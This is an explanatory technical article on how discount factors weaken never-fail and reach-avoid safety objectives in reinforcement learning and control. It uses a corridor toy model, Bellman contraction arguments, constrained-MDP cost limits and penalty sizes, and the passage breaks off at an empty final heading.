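# What discounting costs when an agent's objective is to never fail

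## What does "never fail" mean, and what does a discount factor do?

A never-fail objective requires that a system never enter a failure state. A warehouse robot, for example, must not run into a person, whether in its first hour of service or its fifth year. A reach-avoid objective requires the system to reach a target without entering a failure state on the way. Control theory, reinforcement learning and formal verification (mathematically checking a design against its requirements) all study such objectives. But the methods that compute or learn behaviour for them usually give later events less weight, or cover only a fixed number of future steps. Methods that give later events less weight usually do so with a discount factor, written γ (gamma), which is a number between 0 and 1. They multiply an event's weight by γ once for each step it lies in the future.

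The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an agent learns to make a sequence of decisions. In the standard set-up, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the agent is in some state at each step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward or a cost. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness, the set-up is a Markov decision process. Control theorists call the agent a controller and the environment a plant.

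### A corridor with a one-way door

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of ten cells, and cell 10 is a pit. In cells 1 to 6 the agent can walk either way or stay still. A one-way door leads from cell 6 to cell 7, and beyond it the floor slopes so steeply that the agent slides one cell to the right at every step, whatever action it picks.

```
  1    2    3    4    5    6   |>   7    8    9   |   10
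  ------- safe set --------         - doomed -      failure
```

The pit is the failure set, the states that count as failure. Cells 1 to 6 form the safe set, the states from which some policy avoids failure forever. Here, "stay put" is such a policy. Control theorists call this set the viability kernel. Cells 7, 8 and 9 are doomed states, where the agent has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing.

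Doomed states make safety harder than avoiding a list of forbidden places. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is not enough to keep the agent out of the failure set one step at a time, because at some point that may become impossible. A rule that forbids only the step into cell 10 allows the step from cell 6 to cell 7, but by cell 9 every action breaks the rule. If the slope had a thousand cells beyond the door instead of three, the agent would take longer to fail, but failure would be as certain from the first of them as from the last.

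*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) uses a similar toy model with five states. A spaceship hovers over ground whose pull grows stronger as the ship gets lower, and it can either fall or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. State 5 is the crash. In state 4 the ship is still in the air, but neither thrust level can save it. States 1 to 3 are safe, but a safe state can leave the agent little freedom. In state 3, only one action avoids failure, and the ship can never climb back to state 1 or 2.

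### The two objectives in symbols

Write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the agent passes through, and F for the failure set. The never-fail objective is

sₜ ∉ F for every t ≥ 0,

and the safe set contains each state s from which some policy achieves this when s₀ = s. The difficulty sits in the words "for every t". One fall into the pit refutes the requirement, while no record of past success, however long, establishes it. A proof has to use an invariant: a set of states that contains no failure and that the policy never leaves. In the corridor, cells 1 to 6 are an invariant for any policy that keeps away from the door.

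When outcomes depend on chance, the definition needs a probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, count a state as safe if some policy avoids failure at all times with probability 1. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as safe if the lowest achievable probability of ever violating the constraint is zero. Both definitions are strict. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step has a 63% chance of failing within a million steps, and is certain to fail given unlimited time.

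For the reach-avoid objective, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, give the condition that for some finite time T

s_T is in the target set, and sₜ ∉ F for every t from 0 to T.

T must be finite, but it has no upper limit, so this objective has no end date either.

A reach-avoid objective requires an agent to reach a target and to stay safe only until it arrives. The states that satisfy this objective can therefore differ from the states where the agent can reach the target and can also stay safe for ever, though not necessarily both in one run. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for the difference in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, and the corridor shows both if the target is cell 8. From cell 3 the agent can reach the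 target or stay safe for ever, but not both. From cell 7 it cannot stay safe, but it reaches the target on the next step. Both cells satisfy the objective, although the agent is in the pit two steps after arrival. A designer who also cares about the time after arrival has to choose a target inside the safe set.

### Adding up costs, or taking the worst moment

Reinforcement learning normally scores a policy by its expected total of rewards minus penalties, so enough reward can outweigh a failure. Suppose the agent earns 2 points in each of cells 7, 8 and 9, loses 5 points for falling into the pit, and earns nothing elsewhere. Walking through the door then brings 6 − 5 = 1 point and staying in cell 6 brings none, so the best policy under this objective is to walk into the pit. If the penalty were more than 6 points, staying in cell 6 would be better.

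So an additive objective can produce safe behaviour if its penalty for failure is large enough, whereas the never-fail objective contains no penalty. Massiani and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a sufficient finite penalty always exists and that a larger one does not harm the optimal policy. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute because it depends on the dynamics, the rewards and the discount factor together.

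The alternative is to score a policy by its worst moment. Give each state a safety margin g(s), a number that is positive if the state is allowed and negative if it is a failure. The safety value of a state is the worst margin met from there onwards under the best policy:

V(s) = max over policies of ( min over all t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ) ), starting from s₀ = s.

If the margin is +1 in cells 1 to 9 and −1 in the pit, the safety value is +1 in cells 1 to 6 and −1 from cell 7 onwards. A state is doomed if its margin is positive but its value is negative, as in cell 8. No number of good steps can compensate for the step into the pit, because adding good values to a list does not raise its minimum.

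Margins can also be graded. If g is the distance to the nearest obstacle, V is the closest approach that the best policy has to accept. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis is the branch of control theory that computes such values, and Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, survey the attempts to learn them in place of the usual sums. (They measure violations, so their signs run the other way.)

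The reach-avoid objective has a worst-moment form too. Add a target margin h(s), positive inside the target set. For a policy that arrives at time t, Tabbara and colleagues take the smaller of two numbers, the target margin at t and the worst safety margin up to t:

V(s) = max over policies and times t of min{ h(sₜ), min over τ ≤ t of g(s_τ) }.

This is the undiscounted case of their formula. The result is positive exactly when some policy reaches the target without failing first.

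### The discount factor and the effective horizon

With a discount factor, the sum of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 the sum is undiscounted, so every step counts equally. For values in between, a reward is worth less the later it comes, though the loss can be small over short delays. In an example of Murphy's, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

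The small losses compound. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which a discounted objective still gives weight to events. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9999.

The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, since about 37% of the total weight lies beyond it. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, instead defines it as the point by which half of the weight is used up, and calls 1/(1−γ) the quasi-horizon. By either measure, an agent with γ = 0.95 plans no more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, lets the user choose a small remainder ε and counts the steps needed to cover the rest of the weight. The table gives these measures for four discount factors, with ε set at 1%.

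| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps holding half the weight | Steps holding 99% of the weight | Weight of an event at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 90 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,932 | 46,050 | 0.90 |

All of these figures are in steps, so the time they represent depends on how often the agent acts. Murphy notes that γ = 0.95 amounts to 2 seconds for an agent that acts every tenth of a second. For an agent that acts once an hour, it amounts to 20 hours. The figures also don't account for the size of rewards and penalties beyond the horizon. Massiani and colleagues remark that a large enough reward or penalty can outweigh its discount.

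### The discount factor as a chance of survival

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in an older survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, mention that γ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. Reading γ as a survival probability is the most useful for questions of safety because it turns the discount into a factual assumption that one can check.

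Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, derive the discounted objective from an undiscounted process that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, regardless of what the agent has done. The agent incurs the cost of step k only if the process is still running, which has probability γᵏ, so the step adds γᵏ times its cost to the expected total. Summing over all steps gives exactly the discounted objective. The expected number of steps before the process ends is 1/(1−γ), which is again the effective horizon.

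They then ask what γ an engineer should use. For a plant that makes one decision an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 steps, γ should be about 0.999998. The more familiar value of 0.99 corresponds to an expected life of 100 hours, a little over four days.

The discount factor γ can be interpreted the same way in worst-moment objectives. Hsu and colleagues use γ as the probability that the episode continues in their reach-avoid method. There, γ also makes the update a contraction, so repeated updates converge to a single answer.

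Under the survival reading, discounting makes a doomed state in the corridor look safer the farther it is from the pit. If γ = 0.99 and the agent is three steps from the pit, it falls in with probability 0.99³, or about 97%; otherwise the episode ends first. If the slope is longer and the pit is 1,000 steps away, the probability of a fall drops to about 4 in 100,000. The agent will still fall unless the episode ends first, but the calculation now treats that ending as almost certain.

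### A weight on time in a requirement about all time

A failure at step 1,000,000 breaks the never-fail requirement as fully as a failure at step 1. Time enters the definition only through "for every t", and the worst-moment formula treats all moments alike, so a weight that depends on the time step doesn't fit naturally into either. Even at γ = 0.9999, discounting gives an event at step 1,000,000 a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

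The same effect appears when logicians discount the word "always". In the temporal logics used in formal verification, *always p* is true if p holds now and at every later step. A discounted version has degrees of truth, and a late violation lowers the degree only slightly. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) shows that such an operator has an event horizon beyond which nothing matters. In one of its examples, a discounted "always" reaches a truth value of three quarters as soon as the condition has held now and at the next two steps.

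Discounting preserves the distinction between failing and never failing, but it can make the difference very small. Massiani and colleagues define a policy's discounted risk, which in discrete time is the discount factor γ raised to the power of the step at which the policy fails, or zero if it never fails. A policy is safe if and only if this risk is exactly zero, whatever the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to fail at step 1,000 has a discounted risk of only 0.00004. Anyone who accepts a small positive risk, or adds the risk to a reward, will find it hard to distinguish this policy from one that never fails.

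De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) do not regard this as a defect. In *Discounting the future in systems theory*, they argue that discounting belongs in systems engineering because, for a system that runs without end, a possible bug in the far future is less troubling than one today. Engineers often do see it this way, because someone may find the bug or replace the system before the bug matters. In that case, the requirement is closer to "do not fail before we retire or repair you" than to "do not fail at any time", and the right γ follows from the expected date of retirement or repair, as in the example of the 20-year plant. For a system that nobody plans to retire, choosing any γ below one means assuming an ending that nobody has planned.

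## Why discount an objective that has no end date?

Most researchers who discount a never-fail objective do so for a computational reason. At γ = 1, the equation that defines the safety value has many solutions, and the usual learning methods can converge to a wrong one. Any γ below 1 prevents this by leaving only one solution.

### The undiscounted equation

One way to compute a worst margin over an endless future is to split that future into the present and everything after it. The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin from the next step on. If action a leads from s to s′, this gives

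V(s) = min{ g(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }.

This is the undiscounted Bellman equation for the safety value in a system without randomness. Its right-hand side also defines an update, the Bellman operator B, which turns any guess V into a new guess BV. Value iteration applies this update to all states repeatedly, and each pass is called a sweep.

In the corridor, suppose the first guess is the margin itself, +1 in cells 1 to 9 and −1 in the pit. The first sweep lowers cell 9 to −1, because the agent can only move from there into the pit. The second sweep lowers cell 8, and the third lowers cell 7. Cell 6 keeps its +1, since the agent can stay there. A fourth sweep changes nothing, and the values are correct. After k sweeps, each value is the worst margin the agent cannot avoid within k steps, so a slope of a thousand cells would take a thousand sweeps.

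This calculation works without a discount factor, but only because it starts from a suitable guess.

### Why the starting guess matters

Define the distance between two value functions, ‖U − W‖, as the largest gap between them at any state. The update cannot increase this distance, for two reasons:

1. If no entry of a list moves by more than d, its maximum moves by at most d. So |max U(s′) − max W(s′)| ≤ ‖U − W‖, with both maxima over actions.
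2. Capping two numbers at the same margin cannot push them apart: |min{g, b} − min{g, c}| ≤ |b − c|.

Together these give ‖BU − BW‖ ≤ ‖U − W‖, but the distance may not shrink. Every margin in the corridor is at least −1, so the update leaves a guess of −2 in every cell unchanged, since min{g(s), −2} = −2. It also leaves a guess of −3 in every cell unchanged, so the two guesses stay 1 apart after any number of sweeps.

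Any constant function below the lowest margin is therefore a fixed point, meaning that the update leaves it unchanged. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses these constants to show that the undiscounted operator is not a contraction. They are spurious solutions because they imply that failure is unavoidable from every state, even cell 1.

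Two states are enough to see how this happens. In state A the agent can stay or jump into state B, which is a pit with no exit. The margins are +1 and −1, and the equations are

V(A) = min{ 1, max( V(A), V(B) ) } and V(B) = min{ −1, V(B) }.

The true values are V(A) = 1 and V(B) = −1. But once V(B) is −1, any V(A) between −1 and 1 satisfies the first equation. The agent can stay in A, so V(A) appears on both sides, and putting a wrong estimate in this range into the right side gives the same estimate back.

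| Starting guess (A, B) | Result of value iteration | What the result implies about A |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 (the margins) | 1, −1 | safe |
| 5, 5 | 1, −1 | safe |
| 0, 0 | 0, −1 | undecided |
| −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1 | doomed |
| −5, −5 | −5, −5 | doomed |

The spurious solutions never overestimate safety, so they can make a safe state look unsafe but not a doomed state look safe. At any state, a solution of the equation can't exceed the present margin or the value of the best next state. The same limits apply at each best next state in turn, so the solution can't exceed any margin along that path and is never higher than the true safety value. In a finite problem without randomness, the true value is therefore the largest solution, and value iteration finds it when started at or above the margins. Spurious solutions can still be useless as guidance. In the last row of the table, staying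 in A and jumping into the pit look equally bad.

It is hard to protect a learning algorithm by choosing a good starting guess, because a neural network's first outputs are more or less arbitrary and errors during training can push estimates down later. If one bad update lowers the estimate for A from 1 to 0.4, the equation holds at 0.4 too, and later updates leave it there. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023) describes a related problem, in which a network trained only to make the two sides of the equation agree can do so with a constant output. The problem also occurs outside safety. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) finds that Bellman equations in control commonly have several solutions, only one of which leads to stable behaviour, and that the solution space can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

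### How a factor below one removes the false solutions

Banach's fixed-point theorem, from 1922, applies to contractions, which are updates that multiply the distance between any two functions by at most some fixed factor below 1. Such an update has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the update from any starting guess converges to it. Two different fixed points can't exist, because the update would have to both shrink the distance between them and leave it unchanged.

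Multiplying the future term by γ is enough to make the safety update a contraction. Akametalu and colleagues first subtract a constant L, at least as large as the highest margin, so that no margin is positive and discounting always makes a later event look milder. Their equation, without the adversary that they also allow for, is

U(s) = min{ g(s) − L, γ · max over actions a of U(s′) },

and adding L to U gives the approximate safety value. The two steps of the earlier proof still apply, but the second term now carries a factor γ. After one update, the gap between two guesses U and W is at most

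|γ max U(s′) − γ max W(s′)| ≤ γ‖U − W‖.

Other papers put γ elsewhere in the equation, which can change which states the solution classifies as safe, but the update is still a contraction. Blackwell had already used the contraction argument in 1965 for ordinary discounted sums.

In the two-state example, with L = 1, the shifted margins are 0 and −2. The equation for B has only one solution, −2. The equation for A becomes U(A) = γU(A), and its only solution is 0. Adding L back gives the true values, 1 for A and −1 for B. If the unshifted estimates for both states start at 0, the estimate for A after k sweeps is 1 − γᵏ. Each sweep removes a fraction 1 − γ of the remaining error, whereas the undiscounted update removed none.

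Akametalu and colleagues tested the effect of the starting guess on a larger problem, in which a point mass must keep its position and speed within a box. They used a grid of 161 by 161 states and started value iteration from zero everywhere. The discounted version came within 0.0003 of the solution computed from the standard starting guess, while the undiscounted version did not converge.

Because the computation can start from any initial guess, engineers can also reuse old solutions when a model changes. In a pursuit game on a grid of about half a million states, the same authors made one player more agile and started from the previous solution. This cut the computing time from 417 to 309 seconds when the evader had improved, but only from 301 to 297 seconds when the pursuer had, so the savings can be small.

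The larger benefit is for learning from experience. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table with one value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the entry for the state and action it just used part of the way towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using the next state it observed, so it needs no model of the environment. Hsu and colleagues prove that Q-learning with their discounted reach-avoid equation converges with probability 1 if there are finitely many states and actions and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The step sizes must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

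Recent applied work gives the same reason for discounting. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, use recorded driving data to learn which states let a car on a slippery road avoid both a crash and a skid. The original equation is not a contraction, so they add γ to make it one and then rely on Banach's theorem. *λ-Reachability* (2026), on humanoid robots, likewise treats the undiscounted equation as unsuitable for generating learning targets directly.

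### The price of moving γ towards 1

According to *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), training is stable only if the discount factor γ is below 1, but the learned value matches the true safety value only if γ is close to 1. A γ close to 1 also slows convergence and increases sensitivity to errors. The paper's own method gets its contraction from dividing time and space into steps rather than from discounting.

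Because of the contraction, the error after k sweeps is at most γᵏ times the initial error. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction therefore takes ln 100 / −ln γ sweeps, which is about 460 at γ = 0.99 and 46,000 at γ = 0.9999. The same number of steps holds 99% of a discounted objective's weight, since in both cases γᵏ has to fall to 1%. For the plant with a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, where γ was 0.999998, the reduction takes 2.3 million sweeps.

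For the second cost, suppose every update is off by up to ε, because of rounding, a coarse grid or an imperfect fit. The error after a sweep is then at most γ times the old error plus ε. Over many sweeps this adds up to

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ),

or ε times the effective horizon. At γ = 1 there is no such ceiling, and the bound grows by ε with every sweep. Suppose the corridor's slope had a thousand cells and every update overestimated by 0.001. The undiscounted estimate would start near −1 at the pit and rise by 0.001 per cell going back up the slope. At the top it would be just above zero, and a doomed state would look safe. This is a worst case, because real errors partly cancel.

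Errors in the values can also lead the agent to choose bad actions. Lee and colleagues quote a general bound from Bertsekas for a process that alternates between updating the values and choosing a policy from them. In the long run, the policy's value falls short of the best possible by at most (ε′ + 2γε)/(1 − γ)², where ε is the error in the values and ε′ is the error in choosing the policy. This bound includes the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The table assumes ε = 0.001 and ε′ = 0.

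| γ | Sweeps to cut the initial error a hundredfold | Bound on the lasting error in the values | Bound on the policy's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 0.1 | 19.8 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 1 | 1,998 |
| 0.9999 | 46,050 | 10 | 199,980 |

The corridor's margins run from −1 to +1, so a value estimate within that range can be wrong by at most 2. The policy bound is therefore uninformative from γ = 0.99 upwards, and the value bound is uninformative at 0.9999. Actual errors may be far smaller, but these bounds don't guarantee that.

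A γ near 1 also makes it hard to tell when a calculation has finished. Akametalu and colleagues stop when two successive sweeps differ by less than 0.001. They cite a standard result that the distance to the solution can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the last change. In the two-state example, with γ = 0.9999 and a starting guess of 0 for both states, this rule stops the calculation after two sweeps, with an estimate of 0.0002 for A, whose true value is 1.

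### Neural networks lose the proof

Tables and grids soon become too large, so most practical methods store the values in a neural network. The discounted update still shrinks distances, but the network must then fit the updated values, and the fit can stretch distances by more than the update shrank them.

An approximator with one adjustable number w shows how. Suppose it assigns the value w to state 1 and 2w to state 2. Both states are safe and have the highest margin, so in the shifted equation both true values are 0. If the data contain only steps from state 1 to state 2, then for negative w each update at γ = 0.99 sets w to 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. Starting from w = −1, ten updates take w below −900, so both safe states get very low values. In a table, the same update would change only the value of state 1.

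Baird built a well-known six-state example of this kind in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the divergence to a combination of three ingredients that Sutton and Barto later named the deadly triad: approximating the values, updating estimates from other estimates, and learning from data that a different policy produced. Q-learning with a neural network has all three. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), theorists still do not fully understand Q-learning with approximated values, which can be unstable even when the approximation is linear.

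Divergence is possible but not usual. Deep Q-networks, the standard neural version of Q-learning, reduce the risk by training on random samples of stored experience and computing their targets from a copy of the network that changes more slowly, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Some such methods have convergence proofs, including one reported in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of stored experience. That proof assumes that some setting of the network represents the true values exactly, which a designer can rarely check for a safety problem whose solution nobody knows.

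Hsu and colleagues examined the errors that remain in practice by comparing the network's predictions with what happened when the learned policy ran in simulation. The false-success rate, which covers states where the network predicted success but the policy failed, was 6.6% and 7.9% for two cars, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a game between an attacker and a defender. The exact solution of their discounted equation never predicts success where success is impossible, so these errors come from the learning, not the discount factor.

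For the cars, they reduced the rate to zero by simulating the learned policy from each state and trusting only the simulated outcome. This method requires an accurate simulator. It works for a reach-avoid objective because a successful run ends at the target. A never-fail objective has no end point, so a simulated run can confirm safety only if it returns exactly to an earlier state or enters a set already known to be safe.

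## How much does a limit on discounted cost say about eventual failure?

Most safe reinforcement learning maximizes the usual discounted sum of rewards while keeping a discounted sum of costs below a limit, rather than computing a safety value. If failing has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, the limit bounds the probability of failing within a few multiples of the effective horizon, but it does not bound the probability of ever failing unless the limit is zero.

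### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form, in which rₜ is the reward and cₜ the cost at step t:

maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d.

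They remark that this form suits quantities for which an agent has a budget, such as fuel or total exposure. In their tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, the limit is a mean total cost of 25 in every environment, so a policy can violate a constraint repeatedly and still meet the limit.

For a never-fail objective, only one event needs a cost. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, split failure into two states. The agent pays 1 in the first, then moves to the second and stays there at no further cost, so no run costs more than 1. Let τ be the step of the first failure, or infinity if there is none. The discounted cost of a run is then γ^τ, the discounted risk of Massiani and colleagues, and the limit becomes

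E[γ^τ] ≤ δ.

### Failing before a random deadline

Under the survival reading of the discount factor, γ^τ is the probability that the process is still running when the agent fails. If the process stops at a random step K, averaging over runs gives

E[γ^τ] = P(τ ≤ K),

which is the probability that the agent fails no later than the random stopping step. At γ = 0.99, a limit of δ = 0.01 therefore allows a 1% chance of failing before a deadline that is usually a few hundred steps away at most.

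Wagener and colleagues prove an equivalent statement. The discounted cost is at most δ if and only if

(1 − γ) × [ P(no failure by step 0) + γ P(no failure by step 1) + γ² P(no failure by step 2) + … ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof exchanges the order of two sums. A run that first fails at step τ counts as failed at every horizon from τ onwards, and those horizons have a combined weight of (1 − γ)(γ^τ + γ^(τ+1) + …) = γ^τ.

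So the limit applies to an average over horizons, which can be high even when the probability of surviving to long horizons is zero. At γ = 0.99, horizons of 459 steps or more have a combined weight of 0.99%, so an agent that is certain to fail at step 459 still meets a 1% limit. Milosevic and colleagues give the general case, in which an agent that survives for m steps and then fails with certainty has an average survival probability of 1 − γᵐ. This approaches 1 as m grows.

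Guarantees proved about trained policies use the same weights. Wagener and colleagues train an agent with a backup policy that takes over when a proposed action looks too risky. They prove that the trained policy, running without the backup, has a discounted cost at most ε above the backup policy's, where ε is the error left by learning. If the backup is perfectly safe and ε = 0.01, the trained agent could still always fail at step 459.

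### How long the limit remains informative

A limit on discounted cost does bound the probability of early failure. If the agent fails at or before step T, then γ^τ is at least γᵀ, so

E[γ^τ] ≥ γᵀ · P(τ ≤ T).

Dividing by γᵀ gives

P(failure by step T) ≤ δ · γ^(−T).

The bound starts at δ and grows by a factor of 1/γ with every step. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 2.7% at step 100, 20% at step 300 and 99.8% at step 458. At step 459 it passes 100%, so it no longer excludes anything.

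This bound is the tightest possible without more information about the agent. An agent that fails at step T with probability δ·γ^(−T), and otherwise never fails, has a discounted cost of exactly δ.

A stricter limit extends the informative period only slowly, because the period grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. At γ = 0.99, cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 moves the last informative step from 458 to 1,374. Raising γ extends the period more. With δ at 0.01, the last informative step is 4,602 at γ = 0.999 and 46,049 at γ = 0.9999.

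### Agents that pass the same test

Consider an agent with a constant failure rate of p = 0.0001 per step, starting at step 0. The probability that it first fails at step t is p(1 − p)ᵗ, so its discounted cost is

p + γ(1 − p)p + γ²(1 − p)²p + … = p / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

At γ = 0.99 this is 0.0099, and the agent meets the 1% limit. It fails by step 100,000 with probability 0.99995.

An agent that has a 0.99% chance of failing at the start and never fails afterwards has the same discounted cost as one that runs perfectly until it wears out at step 459.

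| | Failed by step 100 | By step 458 | By step 1,000 | By step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single risk at the start | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| Constant rate of 0.0001 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| Certain failure at step 459 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bound from the 1% limit | 2.7% | 99.8% | none | none |

The discounted cost is the same in all three cases, but the probability of eventual failure ranges from 0.99% to 100%. Since γ^τ is never more than 1, the discounted cost is a lower bound on the probability of eventual failure, so an agent with a high discounted cost is dangerous in the long run.

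The limit is more useful if an engineer knows that the failure rate is constant, because it then caps the rate at roughly δ(1 − γ), which is 0.0001 here, and the engineer can work out the risk over any period. To keep the probability of failure within a million steps to 1%, the rate has to be about 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a discounted cost of about 10⁻⁶. But the evidence that the rate is constant has to come from elsewhere, because an agent that always fails at step 1,375 also has a discounted cost just below 10⁻⁶.

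Two recent variants of the limit address parts of this problem. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) limits the discounted cost still to come after every history the agent can reach, so discounting restarts at each step. A limit of 0.01 on every history before failure excludes the agent that wears out at step 459. At step 1 its failure is 458 steps away, so its remaining discounted cost is 0.01002, which is over the limit. The agent with the constant failure rate still passes, because its remaining discounted cost stays at 0.0099 for as long as it survives.

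*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires the discounted cost of a run to stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ, instead of limiting the average cost. If the only cost is 1 for the first failure, at step τ, the discounted cost is γ^τ, which is within the budget if the failure comes late enough. With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the constraint limits the probability of failure before step 459 but not the probability of failure from then on. A budget of zero would give the never-fail objective with tolerance δ, since γ^τ is zero only if the agent never fails. But at γ = 0.99, standard double-precision arithmetic rounds γ^τ to zero once τ is above about 74,000, so the computed cost is the same for a later failure as for no failure.

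### Tightening the limit to cover a chosen period

Since the bound grows in a known way, a designer can choose a period first and then set the limit strictly enough to cover it. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, do this for an agent that has to stay in an allowed set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Learning algorithms cannot easily optimise that probability directly, so they constrain the discounted share of time that the agent spends outside the set. Keeping this share below δ is necessary but not sufficient. They therefore add slack, meaning that they tighten the constraint by δ[1 − γᵀ(1 − γ)], which leaves

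(1 − γ) × [ P(outside at step 0) + γ P(outside at step 1) + … ] ≤ δ(1 − γ)γᵀ.

Every step up to T has a weight of at least (1 − γ)γᵀ, so the probabilities of being outside the set at steps 0 to T add up to at most δ. The probability of leaving the set at least once in that period is therefore also at most δ.

The allowance shrinks fast as the period grows. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the discounted share of time outside must be below 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ when T = 1,000 and below 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ when T = 10,000. If failure is permanent, the factor 1 − γ is unnecessary and the allowance is a hundred times larger, but for T = 10,000 that is still only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. If a neural network's cost estimates are off by 0.001, they are too inaccurate to show whether a policy meets either limit.

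Paternain and colleagues state that their result covers a window of any chosen length but not all time. It also assumes that a much safer policy exists. To be sure that some policy meets the constraint in the 1,000-step example, they need one whose probability of ever leaving the set is at most 4.3 × 10⁻⁹. If every available policy has a failure rate of 0.0001 per step, no such policy exists, because all of them eventually fail. As T grows, the assumption comes closer to requiring a policy that never fails.

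In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) calculate how much discounting weakens the safety guarantee for runs of fixed length. At γ = 1, their limit on cost guarantees a failure probability of at most δ by step T. At a lower γ, that bound rises to δ times the average of γ^(−k) over steps k = 0 to T. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1.7% for T = 100 and far above 100% for T = 1,000. They still prefer γ below 1, together with a smoothed version of the cost, because it worked better in their experiments. Tightening the constraint can restore the original guarantee, but it makes the policy more cautious.

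### Would a large penalty solve the problem?

Instead of limiting the cost, a designer can subtract a penalty P from the reward when the agent fails. Suppose an action gains 1 point now and causes failure N steps later, while the alternative gains nothing and is safe. The action is worth 1 − γᴺP, so the agent avoids it only if

P > γ^(−N).

| Delay before failure, N | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
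|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 steps | 23,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 steps | 7 × 10²¹ | 149 | 1.6 |

A penalty of 23,000 is awkward but possible, while one of 7 × 10²¹ is impractical when rewards are around 1, because adding 1 to it in double-precision arithmetic leaves it unchanged.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) contains a similar condition for an agent that pays a penalty C at every step after failing. If unsafe actions lead to failure within H steps and rewards lie between r_min and r_max, it is enough that

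C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The proof compares the worst safe future, which has the lowest reward at every step, with the best unsafe one, which has the highest reward until failure. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty C of 0.11 is enough if failure follows within 10 steps. If failure can take 1,000 steps, C must again be about 23,000, and it must apply at every step after failure.

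An agent might accept a penalty even when it is not far in the future. *ROSARL* (2023) studies tasks in which the agent loses 1 point for every move until it reaches an end state, so failing early can save points. In one small example, the best policy under a penalty of 1 always goes to the unsafe state, and only a penalty above 2 makes it go to the goal. The penalty needed also depends on the size of the problem.

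### When a finite penalty is enough

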